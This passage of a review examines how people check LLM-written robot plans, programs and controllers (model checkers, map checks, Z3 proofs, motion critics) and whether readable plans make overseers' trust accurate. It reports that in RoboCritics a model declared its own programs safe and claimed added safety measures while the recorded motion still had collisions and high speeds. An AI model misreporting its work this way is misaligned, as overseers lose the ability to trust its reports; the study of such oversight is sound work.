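One of their examples is an eight-step plan for making tea. The robot checks the timer, heats the water and gets a cup ready. It then pours the tea, adds sugar, stirs, pours the tea again and serves it. The plan contains all three types of error that the method looks for. The second pouring is redundant, a prerequisite is missing because the robot never adds any tea, and the order is wrong because the tea should go in before the water. The corrected plan adds a tea bag, then pours hot water once.

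The logic contributes less than one might expect. For a shorter version of the task, the formula is

$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{heat water} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}\,\text{add tea} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}\,\text{serve}$$

This formula requires all three actions but not their order, so a robot that serves the cup before heating the water satisfies it. VerifyLLM also uses the formula only to give the reviewing model a list of relevant terms, and never tests the plan against it. Grigorev and colleagues found that removing the translation into a formula raised order errors only from 9.47 to 9.80 per plan, while removing the model's review raised them to 16.48.

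VerifyLLM left 9.47 order errors using Claude and 15.12 using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The best of three simpler review methods, all using the same Llama model, left 16.80, so most of the improvement came from the stronger model. The count is also harsh. It compares each plan with a reference plan position by position, so a plan that omits only the first action has an error at every later position.

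Missing actions are more worrying. The plans lacked about ten actions from the reference plan both before and after the review, although they probably included some of these in different words. Current models would likely do better on both counts. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check what such agents do, warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to review it. A person therefore has to read the corrected plan as carefully as the original.

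A model checker is stricter because it explores every state a plan can reach and lists the rules that the plan breaks. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier tool, *VeriPlan* (2025), to do this for everyday plans such as vacations and recipes. But a language model first has to translate the free-text plan into the checker's notation. In one test, it recorded dicing tomatoes as mixing instead of chopping, so a rule about knives would have missed that step. A behavior tree or a PDDL plan avoids this problem because its notation already has a defined meaning. Length may still be an obstacle, since *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study that had applied model checking to realistic plans with hundreds of actions.

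### Checking a program against the current map

Programs are easier to check when they are written in a small language. In *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write in a restricted robot control language instead of ordinary Python. The language has conditions, loops and commands such as `forward 3`, `grasp "bottle"` and `goto 1,4,90`, whose three numbers give a position and a heading.

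VeBot checks a program in two stages. First, a compiler looks for errors in the text, such as a `goto` with only two numbers, a variable without a value, or a `goto` that comes before the command to start the mapping software. It sends the line number and cause of each error to the language model, which corrects the program. The second stage compares each command with the robot's current map. `forward 3` passes only if there are three meters of free space ahead, and `grasp` passes only if the object is within the arm's reach. The filter in Code as Policies looked only for forbidden text, so it couldn't catch a collision.

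VeBot often can't complete the second stage before the robot moves. If a destination is in an unmapped part of the home, the robot drives to the nearest known point it can reach, updates the map, and resumes checking. If a condition depends on which objects the camera will find, the check must wait until the robot has looked. An overseer therefore gets a verdict on the next few commands but not on the whole program.

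VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of 35 simulated household tasks with each of five language models, while three other methods, including Code as Policies, stayed below 60%. On a real robot, it succeeded on 80% to 93% of 15 tasks, depending on the model. A program counted as successful if it ran without coding errors or failures such as collisions. Some instructions were deliberately vague, such as "I am thirsty", and a program that responded by fetching dish soap would count as a success. A person therefore still has to judge whether the robot did the right thing.

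### Proving one property of 174 controllers

A proof covers every permitted input, whereas VeBot checks only the current situation. One of the most detailed recent examples is *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote and refined Python controllers for a simulated steel mill that rolls a hot slab thinner over several passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The team then audited 174 controllers automatically, taking a median of 0.05 seconds each.

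One property they checked is that the mill never rolls the slab thinner than the customer ordered, because nobody can make it thicker again. If $h$ is the current thickness, $g$ the target and $r$ the reduction, the requirement is

$$r \le h - g \quad \text{for every permitted input}$$

To prove this, an automatic prover called Z3 searches for an input that violates the property, meaning one for which $r > h - g$. If Z3 shows that none exists, the property holds. If Z3 finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, which a person can inspect.

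In this case, the proof is short enough to do by hand. The mill's software gives the controller a list of permitted reductions. The list ends at the smallest of three numbers: the mill's limit per pass $L$, 70% of the current thickness, and the thickness left to remove. Therefore

$$r \le \min(L,\; 0.7h,\; h - g) \le h - g$$

Z3 proved the property for all 174 controllers. But nothing in this inequality depends on how a controller makes its choice. The proof would work equally well for one that picked permitted reductions at random. What makes the mill safe is the list and the software that enforces it, and the proof also needs several assumptions about the world:

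- The inputs stay within stated ranges, such as a target between 5 and 15 mm.
- The measured thickness is correct. If the gauge reads 12 mm but the slab is really 11.7 mm thick, a permitted reduction of 2 mm takes it to 9.7 mm, below a target of 10.
- The mill removes exactly as much as the controller requests.
- The controller returns an answer instead of crashing.

Proofs about robots need similar assumptions. For the cup program, a proof that the robot never lifts a full cup would have to assume that `is_full`, an opaque primitive, is always right. More generally, Wan and colleagues state that formal checks are credible only if the criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its physics fit the task.

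The proving software can also be wrong. Another rule required a controller to remove at least as much from a thicker slab as from a thinner one. The audit tool at first "proved" this for 63 controllers, including the one that had scored best in the search. But that controller breaks the rule: for one job, it removes 2.0 mm from a slab 7.00 mm thick and only 0.7 mm from one 7.05 mm thick. The error arose because the tool kept a variable's old value when it couldn't translate a line that changed it. After Siboni and colleagues fixed this, Z3 could prove the rule for none of the 174 controllers. Tests on 207 inputs, most of them random, also did not reveal the best-scoring controller's violation.

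### A safe controller that stops working

The best controller passed every safety rule but failed to finish 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one of them, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm. When the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the remaining reduction was 0.000015 mm more than the 3.4 mm allowed in one pass. The code makes its final pass only if that pass can reach the target thickness, so it requested a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulated mill ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same thickness and the controller repeated its request until the job ended.

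The audit missed the problem because none of its eleven rules required the controller to make progress, not because the 2 mm target was outside the range that the proofs assumed. Siboni and colleagues note that one more rule would have caught it: if at least 1 mm remains and the mill permits a reduction of 1 mm, the controller must request at least 1 mm.

The same controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 other test jobs. The audit rules covered the controller's choices but not the resulting forces.

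### Checking the motion itself

To find excessive force or speed, a checker needs a record of what happens when the program runs. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) builds such checks into a tool that lets people program a robot arm in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a program using commands such as `move_to` and `reduce_speed`. A simulator then runs the program and records the arm's joint angles, the position of each link, the gaps between links, and the time.

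Five checks, called critics, then examine the record for collisions, high joint speeds, use of too much space, gaps that could pinch a hand, and fast movements in the direction the gripper's fingers point. Each returns OK, Warning or Error, with an explanation and a suggested fix.

The joint-speed check compares each recorded moment with the one before. For every link, it computes

$$v = \frac{\lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert}{\tau_t - \tau_{t-1}}$$

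where $p$ is the position of a point on the link and $\tau$ is the time in seconds. If $v$ exceeds the robot's maximum, the check stops and returns Error. If it exceeds only the recommended speed, the check notes a Warning and continues to the end of the record. Suppose a link moves 6 cm in 0.05 seconds. Its speed is 1.2 meters per second, which is above the recommended limit of 1 and produces a Warning if the robot's maximum is higher.

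A reader would have trouble judging link speeds from the program, because `move_to(x, y, z)` gives only a destination. But the check uses the speed of a point to estimate how fast the joint turns, so it might miss a wrist that spins quickly around its own axis.

Kim and colleagues compared these checks with the simpler approach of putting the rules in the model's prompt and telling it to review its own code. On a scale from 0 to 10, the programs averaged 6.3 with the rules in the prompt and 7.7 with checks on the recorded motion. Both approaches scored 8 on one of the three tasks.

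The comparison isn't quite even, because the model used all five permitted attempts when it got feedback from the motion checks but stopped after an average of 2.3 when it reviewed its own code. It often stopped because it had classified the program as safe, although the recorded motion contained collisions, high speeds or unsafe gripper angles. For example, it would write that it had used `reduce_speed(25)` to enhance safety, but the motion still broke the rules. An overseer who relied on that description would have approved an unsafe program.

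### What happened when people used the checks

In the user study, 18 people programmed three tasks, with ten minutes for each. Half of them could run the checks and press a button that sent a warning to the model for an automatic fix. These were the average scores:

| Task | Without checks | With checks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5.56 | 6.78 | Yes |
| Sorting | 5.44 | 6.67 | Yes |
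| Preparing breakfast | 3.89 | 5.56 | No |

The scores came from the same five checks that had given the feedback, so the group that received it knew what was being scored. The results show that people removed warnings. This probably made some programs safer, since a simulated collision is a real fault, but Kim and colleagues didn't compare the check results with robotics experts' judgments. Completing the task also earned no points, so a program that left the arm motionless could score well.

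One participant admitted to "just being kind of lazy" and applied the automatic fixes without studying them. For someone who works this way, the checks replace reading, so any fault they don't cover is likely to go unnoticed. Another participant found that a fix was too cautious and left the arm stuck beside an object it could have passed over.

### Motion checks without a readable policy

Checks on recorded motion don't need readable code, so they also work for VLAs. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied temporal-logic rules to simulated runs of 24 VLAs. Among the kitchen runs that completed their task, 38% to 56% broke at least one rule, depending on the model. An overseer who saw only the success rate would miss these violations.

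Their method also measures how badly a run breaks a rule. For a contact force of $F$ newtons and a limit of 200, the severity is

$$d = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0,\, F - 200)}{200}\right)$$

A force of 201 newtons gives 0.005 and a force of 500 gives 1, whereas a yes-or-no check would treat them alike.

A person still has to decide whether the limits are sensible. Fan and colleagues took the 200-newton limit from a standard for robots that work alongside people, and they count a tilt of more than 15 degrees as a likely spill. But the angle at which a cup spills depends on how full it is, and one filled to the brim would spill well before 15 degrees.

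Most of this evidence comes from simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots and machines, found that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the real robot. In one project that did, 8 of the 10 tasks solved in simulated copies of real scenes also succeeded on the robot. In another, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Results can be much worse: the block-pyramid program never failed in simulation but failed nine times out of ten on the real robot.

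On a real robot, the checker often lacks exact object positions and has to judge the outcome from camera images. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 vision-language models in which the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In studies that reported the direction of the errors, these models tended to label failures as successes.

### From reading the policy to reading the specification

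If a policy is proved to meet a specification, the overseer doesn't have to read the policy, but someone has to read the specification, which isn't necessarily easier. In the game Siu and colleagues studied, people judged specifications correctly only 45% of the time.

The exchange is clearly worthwhile for some requirements. At the steel mill, three short safety rules apply to all 174 controllers and to any that the model writes later. A mill worker can judge a rule such as "Never roll the slab thinner than the order" without knowing Python. Li and colleagues likewise argue that small, stable requirements, such as speed limits and boundaries on where a robot may go, are easier to specify and enforce. Experts can write some of these once for everyone. For example, *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) bases its checks on two international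 safety standards.

No standard covers what a particular person wants on a particular day, however. A language model can translate the instruction into logic, but then the overseer has to check the translation. One U-Define user wanted the cook to receive at least one snack during cooking. The correct formula is

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{cooking} \wedge \text{snack given})$$

The model produced $\mathbf{F}\,\text{snack given}$, which leaves out "during cooking", so a snack the next morning would satisfy it. Four of the 36 translated rules lacked a logical connective in this way. U-Define translates each formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it, so people who can't read logic can at least take part. But the user has to notice that "during cooking" is missing, and the salespeople who reviewed explanations of AI-written code were worst at noticing omissions.

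A planner or prover can't make up for a wrong specification. Li and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o turned descriptions into PDDL problems. Planners could solve 94.4% of the problems, but only 24.8% matched their descriptions. So in about 70% of cases, a planner could have produced a valid plan for the wrong problem. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors, but the fact that a problem can be solved would still be no evidence that it matches its description.

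People who write specifications by hand make mistakes too. Li and colleagues describe an audit that found 22 bugs in seven robot benchmarks. One success check counted a bottle that the robot had knocked off the table as placed in a bin. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, which moved it from last place to first.

Overseers may do better if they look at examples of what a specification allows. A prover that can find a counterexample to a rule can also search for a run that obeys every rule but still goes wrong in an obvious way, such as never finishing. For the steel mill, this search could have found the controller that kept requesting half a millimeter. For the cup, it could find a robot that obeys "never hold a full cup" by standing still. The overseer would then judge one run at a time, which people seem to do better than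 judging a whole specification. They could add the missing rule before the robot moves.

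## Whether readable plans lead to well-placed trust

An overseer who has read a plan, a rule or an example run still has to decide whether to let the robot go ahead. A readable plan might improve that decision, or it might only make the overseer more willing to approve. Many studies can't distinguish these effects because they only ask people how much they trust the robot. For example, *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three conditions using ratings of trust and satisfaction. One condition got the highest ratings, although its advantage in how dependable the robot seemed wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even a clear advantage wouldn't have shown whether people trusted the robot when they should have.

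### Trusting more and trusting correctly

To find out whether trust is well placed, researchers need plans that they know to be right or wrong, and a record of which ones people accept. Suppose half of a robot's plans are right. If an overseer accepts a share $r$ of the right plans and a share $w$ of the wrong ones, the share of correct decisions is

$$\frac{r + (1 - w)}{2}$$

Suppose half of a robot's plans are right, and an overseer accepts 60% of the right plans and 40% of the wrong ones. The overseer decides correctly 60% of the time. After the robot starts explaining its plans, the overseer accepts 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The overseer would probably report more trust on a rating scale, but would still decide correctly only 60% of the time and would accept 50% more wrong plans than before.

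Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, collected both ratings and decisions. They defined a task in PDDL in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms, and showed the plans to 30 online participants in English. Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners:

- A classical planner, whose plans were always right.
- GPT-4o, whose plans were right half the time.
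- GPT-4o with an explanation of whether the plan was right and, if not, what was wrong with it.
- GPT-4o with refinement, where the participant picked one of two lines and the model rewrote the plan from there.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 when they first saw a plan and again after seeing an explanation or a rewritten plan. For the two planners that offered neither, participants learned only whether the plan was right.

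| Planner | Correct decisions (out of 2) | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | 1.76 | Not significantly different from GPT-4o alone |
| GPT-4o with refinement | 1.38 | 4.45 |

The explanations significantly improved decisions, but the researchers wrote them by hand, and participants read whether the plan was right before deciding. With GPT-4o alone, they decided before learning whether it was right. So the experiment shows that people usually accept a correct verdict (they still decided wrongly about one time in eight), but it doesn't show that an explanation without a verdict would help them find errors.

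The result for GPT-4o alone is more encouraging. Participants judged 76% of its plans correctly without help, compared with the 50% they would have judged correctly by accepting every plan. They had all the information they needed, because a reader who tracks the locations of the robot and the balls can spot an impossible step, such as leaving room 1 when the robot is in room 3.

With refinement, trust was slightly higher and decisions slightly worse than with GPT-4o alone, though neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the planner was correcting itself, although the same model wrote the revised plan. That is plausible and would be a serious problem, but the difference in trust has a simpler explanation. Participants who saw GPT-4o alone had just learned that half of its plans were wrong, and nobody told them this about the refined plans.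 Before they learned this, the two trust ratings were almost the same, at 3.97 and 4.12.

### Errors in plans that look fine

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 248 people. It tested software assistants, not robots, and used an old model, GPT-3.5. The six simulated tasks included exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before it ran, some could approve or change each action as it ran, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

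Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50%. Three of the six original plans had flaws, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored about the same. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of participants trusted the flawless plans, but only 3% to 27% distrusted the flawed ones.

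The measure is somewhat harsh. The credit-card plan had a flaw, but the assistant still got the right result in 78% of cases when nobody intervened, so trusting it to work was reasonable. The currency task doesn't have this problem. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both trades in one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. When nobody edited the plan, the assistant failed every time because it left out one of the trades.

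Participants who could edit the plan had learned this rule in a tutorial and had a button for splitting a step in two, but only 10% to 13% of them got the right result. One participant, commenting on the tasks in general, said they mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine". The currency plan correctly described in English what the user wanted, so a reader had to think about how the assistant would carry it out to see the error.

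Having people approve each action helped in one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The result was right in 3% to 6% of cases when the assistant ran unsupervised and in 22% to 23% when people approved each action, so more than three quarters of the supervised trips were still wrong. Letting people edit the plan could do harm. The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and the success rate fell from around 90% to around 80% when people could change it.

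Being able to edit plans also made people less confident in the plans, and approving actions made people less confident in the execution, but neither made their trust more accurate. Lower confidence doesn't help much if it applies equally to good and bad plans.

A robot arm reaching for the wrong cup is easier to notice than a missing currency trade, so a robot's overseer has an advantage over these participants. Current models would also make fewer such mistakes, but rarer mistakes give the overseer less practice at finding them. Even correct plans may lead to wrong results, as about a third did in this experiment, mostly because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

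### A robot that showed its decisions

In an earlier experiment with a physical robot, people's trust and their ability to predict its actions did not always rise together. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps from 64 human demonstrations recorded with a force-measuring glove. One part of the robot's software learned which sequences of actions, such as grasping, pushing and twisting, open a bottle. Another predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot opened bottles most reliably when it used both. The researchers could display either one as an explanation.

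They divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched a video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw a live diagram of the robot's planned actions, a live picture of the gripper with the forces in color, both of these, or a text at the end that summarized why the robot had succeeded or failed. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

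| Explanation | Trust rating | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Action diagram | 81.9 | 64% |
| Forces and action diagram | 82.6 | 64% |

The action diagram raised trust and improved prediction. The picture of the forces didn't significantly improve either, even though those forces helped the robot succeed. The text significantly improved prediction without raising trust.

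Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine more if they can predict what it will do. The text group's results are hard to reconcile with this. An overseer who can predict that the robot will twist the cap without pushing it down has a good reason to trust it less.

The higher ratings aren't evidence of well-placed trust either. All the groups judged the same robot after watching the same videos, so ratings of 72 and 82 can't both match its real ability. The experiment gives stronger evidence that explanations help people predict what a robot will do, and the online studies of CW-Net later found the same for self-driving cars. The experiment also doesn't show that diagrams are better than words, because the diagram appeared while the robot worked and the text appeared only afterward, and a live commentary might have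 done just as well.

Later work suggests that the effect on trust may not last. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, gave people a second task while they supervised a robot and used their behavior to measure how much they trusted it. Explanations affected trust at first, but the effect faded over several trials. Some changes in trust also showed up in people's behavior but not in their survey answers, which is another reason to be careful with rating scales.

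### Whether explanations mainly reassure

Some researchers argue that explanations mostly give false assurance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence rather than judging its content. When the AI was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. This would help explain why so many people accepted the currency plan. It also fits the tendency to accept invalid specifications, the high usefulness ratings for English that didn't help people predict what a car would do, and the participant who applied automatic fixes to a robot program without studying them.

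Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the idea with exam questions in math, physics and chemistry. They chose questions that most of their 125 participants couldn't solve, so people had to rely on what the AI told them. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
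|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures show this effect for the one-sided argument but not for the traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People judged 60% of answers correctly with either the trace or arguments on both sides, and 54% with no explanation. Arguments on both sides led to the fewest acceptances of wrong answers, which matters most when a mistake is dangerous. But each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could be due to chance.

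More worryingly, participants judged answers less accurately when they said a trace had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. If the same is true of robot plans, an overseer should be wary of approving a plan because the reasons for it seem clear.

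### A concrete question, time and the power to change the plan

The case for readable plans is stronger when the reader knows the subject and has a reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people deferred too readily to automated advice and four in which they didn't. All four used experts working on realistic tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that over-deference seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

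*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) let people ask questions about a plan and change it, though again no robot was involved. The 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The afternoon was too short for every activity, so they tried to fit in those worth the most points. If someone asked how to find time to cook dinner, the system might reply that they would need to cancel the sports match. One group asked questions in their own words through a language model, and the other chose questions from a fixed set.

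Both groups scored about 21 out of 27 on average. People in the language-model group who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The other group didn't show this pattern, which suggests that the correlation isn't just due to keen participants asking more questions and planning better. People in a pilot study struggled to think of questions, so the researchers had the system suggest some, and these made up 62% of the questions the language-model group asked.

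The closest test on a real robot is *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model turns an instruction into a plan for two robot arms and a simulator shows what would happen. Thirty-five people used three versions of the system for kitchen tasks such as setting a table. One hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one also let people open each step, play it in the simulator and change details such as where to put a cup.

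People felt more in control, and found the robot more transparent, when they could see and edit the plan than when they couldn't see it. Just seeing the main steps made no significant difference. People who could edit also revised their plans more often, about seven times compared with four, and ran more simulations. One participant found the list of steps useful for spotting where the system had understood the task differently, which anyone who knows what they asked for can check.

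But the tasks succeeded no more often, and editing the plan took more work than only viewing it, especially in the easiest task. Schroder and colleagues didn't plant faults in the plans or record how often people approved a bad one, so it's unclear whether the higher transparency ratings reflect better judgment.

Being able to change a plan isn't enough, since many people in the currency task could do so and still missed the error. They seem to have lacked a reason to doubt a particular step. A prompt to check that each step contained only one trade would probably have exposed the problem. In the task with the balls, people could ask at every line whether the robot was in the right room. For the cup, "What will the robot do if the cup is half full?" is a better question than "Is this plan all right?" *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends requiring people to consider why a recommendation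 might be wrong. This seems sensible, but none of the robot experiments described here tested whether such questions lead overseers to reject more bad plans and keep the good ones.

Even good questions may stop working once they become routine. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people planned software tasks with language models. Before the session, their trust in language models in general averaged 3.6 out of 7. During the session, their trust in the system averaged 5.5. They often checked intermediate results early on but did so less in the second half, as they hurried to finish.

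A home robot will be in use for years. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that the most important case is the user who trusts a robot too much after many uneventful handovers, which single-session studies can't observe. It proposes that new users experience a robot's limits in structured sessions before they use it unsupervised. For the care worker, this could mean watching the robot misjudge the dark mug on the first day, before it has cleared a hundred ordinary cups without a mistake.
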